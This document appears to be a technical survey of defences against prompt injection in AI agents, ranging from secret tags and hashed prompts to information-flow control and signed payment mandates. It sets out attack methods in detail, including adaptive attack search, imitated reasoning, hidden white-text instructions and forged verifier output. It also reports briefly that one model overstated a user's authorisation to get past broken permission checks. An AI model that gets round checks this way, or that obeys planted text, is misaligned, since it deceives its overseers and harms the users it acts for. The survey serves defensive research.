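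On a separate benchmark of 510 simulated tool-use cases, no attack succeeded against either model. The loss of quality on Llama 3, 1.6 points out of 10, is large for something that affects every harmless request, though Wang and colleagues call it small.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to find out which ones mattered. The tailored attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 6–18% of cases without the secret tags, and in 34–56% without the written policy on how the model should sort its answers. So the protection came more from the model following plain-English instructions than from the secret tags. They list this dependence on instruction-following as a limitation.

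In July 2026, *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* reported new attacks on FATH, tested with two more recent models. The attacks got the model to place the planted answer in the authorised section, even when it had detected the injection. They did not guess or steal any tags. On question-answering tasks, the stronger attack succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-5-Chat and 49% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while a weaker one reached 33% and 22%. On tasks involving web addresses, the weaker attack succeeded 5% of the time with GPT-5-Chat but 42% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The extraction program worked correctly every time, since it passes on whatever the model has put between the right tags.

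The two models faced different attacks, so these results don't show that GPT-5-Chat is easier to fool than GPT-3.5. The people who ran the attacks were also promoting a rival design, which gave them a strong reason to look for failures, though a real attacker would have one too.

### When the attacker goes second

Neither of the original tests gave an attacker much chance to learn from failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers that chance against 12 other defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of them, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, are similar to FATH but don't rely on a secret. Spotlighting marks out text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the standard list of attacks succeeded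 as rarely as 1% of the time. A search program that repeatedly revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One common technique was to present the malicious task as a step that the user's own task required. This leaves the delimiters intact and exploits the extra emphasis on the user's request, because the model treats the planted task as a way of fulfilling that request.

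*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer attack. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine different defences, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all their secrets, the first two within ten rounds. These results are a problem for the prompted version of Signed-Prompt, which keeps its secret word in the model's instructions.

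The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery and let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. Its task was relatively easy because a program can search for a known secret. The manager could not use a similar search to detect that the summary describes the margins wrongly.

### Hashes that code checks and the model cannot

Later designs do some of the checking in code. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of the same name and compares it to HTTPS for web sites. Its contributors include people from Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase. The application computes a hash from each request's origin, content and metadata, and writes the hash into the tag that encloses the request. Code can check the hash before the model processes the prompt and reject a prompt that fails. Code also enforces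 a "behaviour certificate", a list of the tools, files and commands that the agent may use.

The remaining controls are text in the context window. Tags separate the user's messages from tool output, a standing notice warns the model about planted instructions, and another block states the company's policies. These controls work only to the extent that the model follows them.

As in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the white line would pass the hash check because it is already in the report when the application computes the hash. Neelou and colleagues seem to accept this. In all three of their attack scenarios, they rely on other controls to block the attack and use the authenticated prompts as a record for audits and investigations. In one scenario, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number. The certificate stops the agent from scheduling payments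 automatically, and under a written policy, the model should ask a person to confirm the account. If the model ignores the policy, the wrong number can still reach the employee who makes the payment.

In another of their examples, an email assistant has a written policy not to process messages labelled "Confidential", a rule that code could enforce. The mail tool returns the week's messages, ten of them confidential, and the assistant reports that it has left those ten out. By then they are already in its context window, along with any instructions planted in them. A few lines of code could have filtered them out by label beforehand. The standing notice in a neighbouring example is also awkward, because it classes the user's own messages as external content and tells the model to treat all external instructions as untrusted. The model has to infer that it should still do what the user asks.

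Neelou and colleagues liken the hashes to signed requests between programs, which use a secret key, but they don't mention a key when describing the hash, so it may protect a stored prompt no better than a bare hash. They write that the standing notice "significantly reduces attack success rate", but give no measured rates. They acknowledge that their method adds tokens to every prompt. They also warn that models may interpret the notices differently, that small models may not reason well enough to apply them, and that attacks hidden in images could get past them.

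*Prompt Fencing* (2025) replaces the hash with a cryptographic signature over each segment of the prompt. The signature also covers the segment's type and trust rating, so nobody can change a web page's rating from untrusted to trusted without detection. If any segment fails verification, the application rejects the entire prompt, which is a rule that code can enforce exactly. Another rule forbids content in an untrusted segment from changing the interpretation of content in a trusted one. The signature lets the application verify the trust rating, but the model interprets the content and can still disregard the rating.

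### Labels that block attention

Contextual Integrity Verification, which Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposed for open models, tries to close this gap by changing the model's computation. Every token gets one of five trust levels, in descending order: system, user, tool, document and web. The application then computes

tag = HMAC(K, token || trust level || position)

with a secret key K that the model and the attacker never see. If somebody changes a token or promotes it to a higher level, the tag no longer matches and the software ends the request.

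The labels then control attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from one token to another. At each layer, a token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The model gives each of these a score, s, and converts the scores into weights proportional to e^s. Suppose the only tokens available are one word of the manager's request, with a score of 1, and one word of the white line, with a score of 3. Their weights are about 12% and 88%. If code replaces the 3 with minus infinity, the white line's weight is exactly zero and the request's is 100%. The attacker's wording cannot prevent this, because the code uses only the label. Of the schemes so far, this is the only one in which ordinary code determines how much a label affects the model's internal processing.

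Gupta tested the method on Llama 3 8B with two fixed collections of attacks, one of 100 prompts and one of 246. The undefended model failed on 54% of the first collection and 48% of the second, and the protected model failed on none. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1% of the protected model's output tokens matched those of the unmodified model. The protection increased the average response time from about 4.4 seconds to 9.2. The labels and tags need 33 bytes per token, or about a megabyte for a context of 32,768 tokens.

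Gupta also offers a proof that a lower-trust token cannot influence the final state of a higher-trust one. The proof requires the software to stop higher-trust tokens from reading lower-trust ones. The formula for the mask, which Gupta prints twice, stops the opposite flow:

| | User-level token reads web-level token | Web-level token reads user-level token |
|---|---|---|
| Mask as printed | allowed | blocked |
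| Mask that the proof needs | blocked | allowed |

The printed mask could help keep the system prompt secret from web-level tokens, which is another of Gupta's goals, but it would not keep a planted instruction away from trusted tokens. This does not look like a simple notation error, because a later passage adds a correction for low-trust tokens that cannot access high-trust context, and the printed mask would block that access. The released code may work differently.

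Even with the right mask, the white line can still influence the output. A generated token takes the lowest trust level in its history, so once the quarterly report is in the context, the summary's tokens drop to document level, where the proof allows them to attend to the white line. They have to attend to the report to summarize it, and the white line is part of the report. The proof does protect the tokens of the manager's request, but these models process text from left to right, so a report that comes after the request could not have influenced those tokens anyway. The printed mask is worse, because the summary's tokens could attend to the report but no longer to the request.

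The low label on the summary is still useful, because code outside the model could refuse to send mail based on document-level text. That protection comes from the code rather than the attention mask.

It is therefore unclear what produced the perfect score. Gupta describes replacing the model's "20 decoder layers", but Llama 3 8B has 32. If the other 12 kept ordinary attention, information could cross the trust boundary there. In another experiment, removing the HMAC raised the attack success rate to 7.1%, which is also odd because attackers in the threat model supply only text and the application assigns the labels. Gupta assumes an attacker who adapts, but the published results come from the two fixed collections.

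The method also has practical limits that no correction to the formula would remove. It requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model cannot install it. As Gupta notes, it does not address attacks between texts at the same level. The labels also record the channel through which text arrived, so if the manager copies the report's text into the chat window, the white line gets the same trust as the request.

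### What a model registers as the speaker

An attack can succeed without changing a correct source label if code leaves the model free to decide how much weight to give it. To find out why, Ye and colleagues built probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations at one token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token. A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognize either the user tags or the way users write, because the two occur together.

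So they took passages of ordinary web text without dialogue and wrapped identical copies in the tags for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They trained the probe on 1,250 sequences per model. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the difference the tag made.

They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probes classified the reasoning passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. This confirmed that the probes worked on a kind of text they had not been trained on. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, the probability for the reasoning passages was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation in user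 tags, it was 85%, and the probes gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

They then extended the experiment from one conversation in one model to 200 real conversations and four models. They put the user's words inside tool tags, where a command planted in a document would appear. The words registered as the user's with a probability of 76–88%, and as tool output with a probability of at most 20%. The tag had some effect, but the style of the text had a much larger one.

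Ye and colleagues next linked this measure to behaviour. They wrote 212 templates around a single command to upload a private file, varying the layout and what the templates claimed about the speaker. They hid the resulting text in web pages, asked an agent to summarise the pages, and recorded 1,000 attempts. The agent complied in 2% of cases in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. Templates that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the collection but all of the top 5% on this measure. Even among those templates, commands that registered more strongly as the user's succeeded more often.

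This correlation could have another cause, such as some templates being more persuasive for unrelated reasons. A separate test on chat requests gives better evidence about cause. Ye and colleagues attacked models with imitations of their reasoning, then had another model rewrite each imitation in a different style while preserving the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across the 626 attempts in both styles, the success rate rose from 9% in the group that registered least as reasoning to 90% in the group that registered most. On the measure of how strongly text registered as reasoning, the imitations averaged 79%, higher than the models' genuine reasoning at 68%. Rewriting may have changed more than style, but the argument itself probably contributed little, since absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

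Cryptography makes source labels harder to forge, but an attacker doesn't need to forge them. The user tags in the gardening test were genuine, and the style of the text still overrode them. Labels may also lose force in long contexts. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less as a system instruction the later it appears, and that adding system tags later in the context did not change this.

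The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better. The probes might also help with defence. The application knows where each passage came from, so it could compare this with the role the model appears to assign and raise an alarm when they differ. Their paper leaves this as an open question. Such a statistical detector would miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, but an attacker would have to fool it while keeping the style that makes the attack work.

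### How far training has narrowed the problem

Developers have meanwhile trained models to resist injected instructions, and the published rates have fallen steeply. The figures for Anthropic's models in 2026 come from tests with quite different conditions:

- In browser tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model of April 2026, attackers breached 1 of 148 environments (0.68%), against 80.41% for the earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Additional safeguards brought the figure to zero.
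- When the same model operated a computer, a single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time, against 17.8% for Opus 4.6.
- In coding tests of the June models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that went through the system card, gives the test condition as 200 attempts per scenario.

The success rate fell by a factor of about 40, from 17.8% to 0.43%, so figures from 2024 are out of date. But progress has been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that its scores on coding and computer use were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2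 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release of a further generation to 9 November.

The percentages also depend on what the tester counts. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so a company whose application resembles one of them would face a higher rate than 0.41%.

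Low rates also don't show how a model resists. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that identifies the planted text as tool output, which should protect it however the attack is worded, and one that has learned to recognise familiar attacks. They think the models they studied had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The newer models may have improved in either way, and only new kinds of attack, or probes like theirs, would show which.

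### Why the model cannot settle authenticity by itself

Even a capable model would struggle to verify signatures by reasoning alone before obeying instructions. Verifying one Ed25519 signature takes roughly 3,700 multiplications of 77-digit numbers, or more than 20 million single-digit multiplications by the school method, and one mistake makes the result wrong. A MAC takes less arithmetic, but the model would need the secret key in its context window, exposed to the kind of attacker that extracted all the secrets from three models in the April tests.

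An agent that can run software can check a signature more easily, because an ordinary program verifies it in well under a millisecond. The program's verdict is exact, but it reaches the model as a few more tokens, perhaps "signature valid", and a planted passage can contain the same words. The model then depends on tags and style again to identify which verdict came from the program. Ye and colleagues did not test imitations of a verifier's output, but their results give little reason to expect that a model would reliably distinguish them from the real output.

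Signing the verdict doesn't help either, because something has to check the second signature, and the result of that check is also text. The public key has the same problem, since a key that arrives in the context could be the attacker's. The developer could train the genuine key into the model, but the model would still need an outside program to do the arithmetic and would still get the result through its context window.

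So code has to act directly on the result of the signature check, and the model doesn't need to know whether the signature was valid. A verification tool that the model controls still helps somewhat, because an attacker has to imitate its reply or persuade the model not to call it, but the model can be persuaded at that step too.

The same difficulty applies to messages that claim to come from the company that made the model. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give quoted text, attachments and tool output no authority by default. These rules are sensible, and models have to apply them by judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as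 a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. It also reports that, to get past broken permission checks, the model overstated what the user had authorised. So an agent may itself have written a false claim of authority in its context, and a label marking the text as the agent's would be accurate even though the claim is false.

Anthropic also writes in its constitution that it hopes to establish trusted communication with Claude in both directions, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. A developer that runs its own model could partly achieve this without cryptography by reserving a marker for its own statements, deleting that marker from everyone else's input, and training the model to associate the marker with the company. The guarantee would depend on the deletion, which ordinary code can perform exactly. It would not cover copies of an open model on other people's machines, where the operator can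 insert the marker. Developers also test their models with invented scenarios, so the company would have to keep the marker out of those tests for it to be reliable. Even without the marker, a planted message in the company's usual tone might persuade the model.

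## Source labels enforced outside the model: LLMbda and CXI

Ordinary software can keep a source label attached to a value and refuse an action because of it, whether or not the model respects the label. This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied it to AI agents in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Every value in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both values are, and only people allowed to read both may read it.

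Any part of a model's input can affect any part of its output, so the software has to give the whole output the strictest label in the context window. Once the white line is in the context window, everything the model writes is untrusted, including its decision to email the board. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern avoids this by splitting the work between a planning model, which chooses the actions and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but cannot call tools.

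CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the planning model write a short program before anyone opens the report:

```
report  = read_file("quarterly.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_email("board", summary)
```

The white line can change the summary, but it cannot add a fourth step or a second recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter also tags every variable with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy at each tool call.

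Agents complete far fewer tasks under such checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES let no real attack through on the AgentDojo benchmark, but it finished only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent without checks.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

Tracking labels correctly is difficult. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that leaks whether a customer is rich. The program first sets a variable to "rich", then corrects it unless the customer's balance is high. CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the correction runs. For a rich customer the correction doesn't run, so the variable stays labelled as public and the program sends an email based on it.

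The second leak is outside the tracked program, in an ordinary Python loop that starts a new run when one fails. Whether a run fails can depend on a secret. Each failure reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who can cause many reruns can extract the whole secret.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such mistakes by proof. Every value has the form *l:v*, where *l* is a label and *v* is the content it is attached to. If the revenue figure from the report is untrusted:412, subtracting trusted costs of 365 gives untrusted:47. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program. When the program branches on untrusted text, that label becomes untrusted, and so does everything the program computes inside the branch.

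To call a model, the program adds a prompt to the conversation so far, *c*, and the interpreter randomly draws a reply *r* with probability P(*r* | *c*). The reply takes the conversation's label. If the reply is code, the program may run it, but the code starts with that same label. Two more operations copy and clear a conversation, so a developer can write the dual-LLM split in a few lines. A tool can also assert that an argument has an acceptable label, and the run stops if it doesn't.

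Noninterference is the property that one kind of input has no effect on another kind of output. To state it for a random program, take two starting states, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in their untrusted parts, such as the quarterly report without and with the white line. Let P(*t* | *x*) be the probability that the run finishes with the trusted result *t*. For a program that always finishes, the theorem of Garby and colleagues gives

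P(*t* | *x*) = P(*t* | *x′*) for every *t*.

So if two runs differ only in untrusted input, their trusted results have the same distribution. The theorem also holds for secrecy, with secret inputs in place of untrusted ones and public results in place of trusted ones.

Suppose the manager asks for the summary to go to "the right committee". The planning model reads only that request, and it picks the board 70% of the time and the audit committee 30% of the time. Adding the white line to the report would leave those probabilities exactly the same, as would trying two hundred reworded versions of it. But the summary has an untrusted label, so the theorem does not rule out the white line changing "margins fell" to "margins are healthy" every time.

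The theorem is exact even though the model is random because it compares two distributions rather than predicting an outcome. It doesn't require the model to resist injection, so P could describe a model that obeys every planted instruction it reads. It does assume that each reply depends only on its own conversation, which would be false if a provider carried memories from the quarantined conversation into the planning one. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and also wrote the interpreter in it, so the theorems cover the program that calls the model.

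### Runs that never finish

The full theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning it allows untrusted input to affect whether a run finishes. Suppose the program tells the quarantined model who will read the summary, and does arithmetic on a revenue figure that the model extracts. The white line could make the model return a word instead of a number whenever the reader is the audit committee, which would crash the arithmetic.

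| | Board | Audit committee | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| White line that causes crashes | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Change that the theorem rules out | 50% | 50% | 0% |

For programs that may not finish, the theorem replaces equality with a weaker condition, which amounts to

Σ max(P(*t* | *x*), P(*t* | *x′*)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all trusted results. The first two rows satisfy it, since 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The first and third do not, since 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Garby and colleagues also bound the difference between the distributions, measured as half the sum of the gaps, by the average probability of not finishing. In the first two rows both quantities are 10%.

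Of the runs that finish, 87.5% now go to the board. If outside software restarts every crashed run until one succeeds, the attacker has cut the audit committee's share from 30% to 12.5%. CaMeL's retry loop has the same weakness. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, does its retrying on invented data and runs a final version on the real data only after its program works.

### Randori on banking tasks

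Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine planted attacks per task and three repetitions of each pairing. They ran CaMeL for comparison. These are the results with GPT-5.2 (some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't complete, which is why the totals differ):

| | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
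| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |

No attack on Randori succeeded with two other models, so the total is 2 successes in 1,296 runs. But CaMeL with its checks off resisted attacks about as well with GPT-5.2, because it still had the dual-LLM split. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The attack counts are therefore weak evidence for the labels, and the proof is a better reason to trust them. The comparison of completed tasks is also not like for like, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and in a looser form.

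Randori's planning model can also write an endorsement into the program, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Without endorsement, the agent could not pay a bill from a file, because the account number would be untrusted and the payment tool would refuse it. With one of the other models, removing endorsement reduced completed tasks from 36 to 30. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of a bill file with a fraudulent payment request, and the program endorsed what it read there.

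A second theorem covers programs with endorsements, but only for secrecy. Endorsing an untrusted value can't leak a secret, whatever value the attacker chooses. The guarantee about trusted results, which is the one that matters for prompt injection, doesn't apply to anything the program has endorsed. The remaining protection is that the planning model decides what to endorse before the agent reads any untrusted text.

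### CXI: authority for each field of an action

An agent has to run inside LLMbda's interpreter to get its guarantees. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), which puts the decisive check just before an action takes effect. Rajagopalan and Rao's enforcement point tests an action against intersected policies. CXI also considers what led the model to choose each part of the action.

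A CXI policy protects the fields of each tool call that select or authorise an effect, such as the tool, recipient, attachment or approval fields. Only trusted data may fill these fields, unless a typed release permits a specific untrusted value. For example, if a log from an automated software test names the file that failed, ordinary code can check that the name is a valid path inside the project and issue a release for it. The release lets the agent open that file, but it is valid only for the file-path field, so the same log cannot fill the approval field with the word "approved".

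Other text may go into opaque data slots, such as the body of a comment, where it cannot authorize any action. If another agent later reads the comment, that agent's gate must again treat it as untrusted input.

Some content, such as a patch (a set of edits to a program's code), acts on the system that receives it. For a patch, trusted code works out the exact effect on a particular version of the project and authorises only that effect. The gate then puts the whole action into a standard form, the manifest, which includes hashes of the authorised effect and of the evidence for each protected field. It also ties a single-use permission for the call to this manifest, so an altered or replayed call fails.

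This would stop an attack that Rajagopalan and Rao's policies can let through, in which the model sends the salary file to all staff by permitted internal mail. The file's name may well appear in a trusted company directory, but if the white line led the model to attach the file, CXI treats the attachment field as untrusted and rejects the call.

To apply that rule, the software has to determine what influenced a field. In the strictest version for open models, the model generates each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted data and valid releases. Some faster versions instead block attention to the untrusted text. Words that the model wrote after reading that text can also carry its influence, so CXI's stronger checks block attention to those words too. With closed models, one call extracts typed facts from the untrusted text, and separate calls that don't receive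 that text fill the protected fields.

### What the CXI experiments measured

Santos-Grueiro found that, in one adversarial set, open models proposed an unauthorised field in 196 of 300 cases, and in 67 of 300 when the prompt explained the field policy. None of these proposals reached execution. In another 192 cases, checking only the call's format let an unauthorised action through every time. CXI blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every harmless one.

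The larger tests used complete tasks:

- On AgentDojo, agents attempted 720 episodes under six defence conditions and completed 199 of them safely. Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call among the actions that the gate admitted.
- On 400 programming episodes, agents completed 231 safely, again with no unauthorised execution. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the gate had no authorisation for the effect, and 35 because the authorised change did not solve the task.

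The 58% completion rate on the programming tasks is low, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from CXI because the reported figures include no run of the same episodes without the gate. The clearest loss from CXI is the 61 missing authorisations, 15% of the episodes. Some of the parsing failures may also come from the strict output format. The AgentDojo total is even less informative because it pools the six conditions.

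Santos-Grueiro defines an escape as an execution without authority under the policy, so a gate that works as designed will score zero escapes even if the policy is wrong. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included releases valid for too many fields and approvals accepted in plain language. Santos-Grueiro fixed them and warns that independently written policies would need the same review.

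### When untrusted text has to decide

Both designs work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do, but many requests don't. Costa and colleagues count 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as requiring the agent to see some data before it can choose its next action. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) acknowledges that a program fixed in advance cannot handle "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says".

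FIDES offers a partial workaround. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The answer is untrusted, but it is a single bit, which is too little to carry a planted instruction.

*Trident* (2026) turns this idea into a running budget, measured in bits. Its planning model may see only answers from a fixed list, and each answer uses log₂ of the number of answers on the list. Asking whether an email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. A second budget covers learning whether certain actions succeeded. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. If both are zero, only one sequence is possible. This bound, too, is exact for a random system once the models' random choices are fixed, and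 its proof is machine-checked.

The bound grows quickly, since twenty yes-or-no answers allow more than a million sequences. It also doesn't measure how much harm each sequence does. A separate policy limits the harm by allowing payments only to suppliers on file and only up to $5,000, with the account number taken from the company's own records. The attacker can still affect the amount, up to that cap. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on browser agents, calls this kind of attack data injection rather than instruction injection, because it changes the facts the agent acts on.

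On 45 tasks designed to depend on untrusted content, Trident completed 54–74% under attack, depending on the model, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the doubtful calls. The budgets in those runs were too large to run out, so the completion rates do not come with a tight bound on what an attacker could do. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always separate the user's intent from the attacker's when a request is as open as "Do what Jane's email says".

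Randori's endorsements are less restrictive than Trident's answers. An account number has so many possible values that a bit budget would do little to restrict it. Garby and colleagues sketch a version of endorsement limited to short lists of values, but it would reject the account numbers that Randori most needs to endorse.

### Correct proofs about wrong labels

A noninterference theorem applies to labels that people assign. If the company labels the quarterly report trusted because the finance department signed it, the white line in it is trusted too. The planning model may then read that line and send the salary file without violating the theorem.

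Labelling is harder in practice than in benchmarks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. It could mark everything untrusted, but then the agent could do little without endorsements or human approval.

The rules that tools apply to labels can also be wrong. Randori's published rule for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient. Its rule for scheduled payments requires a trusted amount but sets no condition on the recipient, so an account number from an attacker's file could reach a scheduled payment without endorsement. The theorem holds for either rule because it guarantees only that the label is accurate when the tool checks it.

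Labels are also hard to keep precise when the agent's code runs outside the tracked language. *Kairos* (2026) describes tracking individual values through a language model's computation as an open problem. A monitor at the agent's boundary therefore has to either label everything the agent writes as strictly as everything it has read, which blocks harmless work, or infer each value's origin by comparing it with earlier inputs, which can be wrong.

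### Where labels still need signatures

Inside one interpreter, a label is a field in memory that the model cannot write to, so a signature would add nothing. But when the company's agent sends the revenue figure to an outside auditor's agent with the label "from the ledger", the auditor's software receives the label as ordinary text. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) points out that an unsigned statement of origin in a message between agents is part of the content and cannot prove where the content came from.

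*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) has a trusted issuer sign a list that ties each field to its source and to a hash of its value, so a label cannot be moved to a different value. The paper also shows why signing each message is not enough. Suppose a company approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a compromised intermediate program replaces that name with the attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid, but it proves only which program produced the message. The design therefore requires a trusted directory to sign a separate statement that the account belongs to merchant 9.

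In a simulation with 2,560 deliberately broken chains, the full design let no harmful action through. The best partial design, which combined a policy gateway with a final check, let 65.6% through. The simulation used no language model, and Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, wrote both the faults and the defence, so the test shows only that the checks work on faults they anticipated.

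The auditor still has to decide how much to trust another company's label. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends passing a message's verified origin to the receiving agent's own flow control. The auditor would then treat a figure that the company has signed and labelled "trusted" as a figure from that company, and the auditor's own policy would determine which actions it may influence.

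## Signed purchase mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent buys something, the shop, the buyer's wallet and the payment processor usually belong to different companies, and each needs evidence that the buyer agreed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that evidence as signed authorisations called mandates. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, an industry association for open standards. The alliance is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

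### From three mandates to two

In version 0.1, AP2 defined three mandates:

- The Intent Mandate describes what the buyer wants. The shopping agent drafts it, and the buyer signs it if the agent will pay while the buyer is away.
- The Cart Mandate fixes the items, the price and the delivery address. The merchant signs it to commit to the sale. A buyer who is present then approves and signs it, typically with a key stored in the hardware of a phone.
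- The Payment Mandate informs the card network and the buyer's bank that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present. It refers to the cart and carries the buyer's authorisation.

An Intent Mandate could list product codes, but it also contained the agent's plain-language description of the buyer's request. The buyer therefore signed text written by a model, and the merchant had to judge whether a sale matched it.

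Version 0.2 replaces much of that judgement with rules that code can check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate authorises the items and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the payment processor, the card network and the credential provider, which is typically the buyer's digital wallet. Each kind can be closed, covering one finished purchase, or open, setting constraints, such as a maximum price, on a purchase the agent has not found yet.

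| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer present | buyer signs the Cart and Payment Mandates | buyer signs closed Checkout and Payment Mandates |
| Buyer absent | buyer signs an Intent Mandate | buyer signs open mandates, and the agent signs closed ones |
| Limits on the agent | partly in ordinary language | constraints, each with a defined check |
| Merchant signs | the cart | the checkout, which both closed mandates identify by its hash |

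The buyer approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model. The protocol allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandates with its own key. The signature then shows what that company's software recorded as the buyer's approval, much like the root signature in Rajagopalan and Rao's design.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the manager needs a headset. A store sells two suitable ones, at $80 and $115. The manager asks a shopping agent to buy one for at most $120, then goes into a meeting.

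1. The agent asks the manager's wallet which payment methods are available and drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate names the store and lists both headsets as acceptable. The Payment Mandate names the store as payee and caps the amount at $120.
2. The trusted surface displays the drafts, and the manager approves them with a fingerprint before leaving. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another program cannot use them without the agent's private key.
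3. The agent reads the listings and picks the $80 headset. The store signs a checkout with the item and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the store's signed checkout, and each also contains a hash of its open mandate.
5. The wallet verifies the Payment Mandates, checks the amount against the cap and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The store compares the Checkout Mandates with its own checkout and with the list of acceptable headsets, then starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
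7. The store and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager stays, the agent needs no open mandates. It sends the finished cart to the trusted surface, and the manager approves the closed mandates directly.

These checks run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a model to handle the conversation, and they protect well against tampering. A thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't attach it to another cart, because the hashes would differ. If the store raises the price, it has to produce a new checkout, which the mandates won't match.

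### A valid purchase of the wrong headset

None of this controls how the agent chooses between the headsets in step 3, where it reads text written by the merchant that could contain a prompt injection. AP2's security section assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires developers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the constraints to ensure that the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" even when the agent chooses badly.

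Suppose a false statement in the store's listing leads the agent to pick the $115 headset. The price is under $120, the headset is on the list, and the store has signed the correct price. Every check passes, and the manager pays $35 more than necessary.

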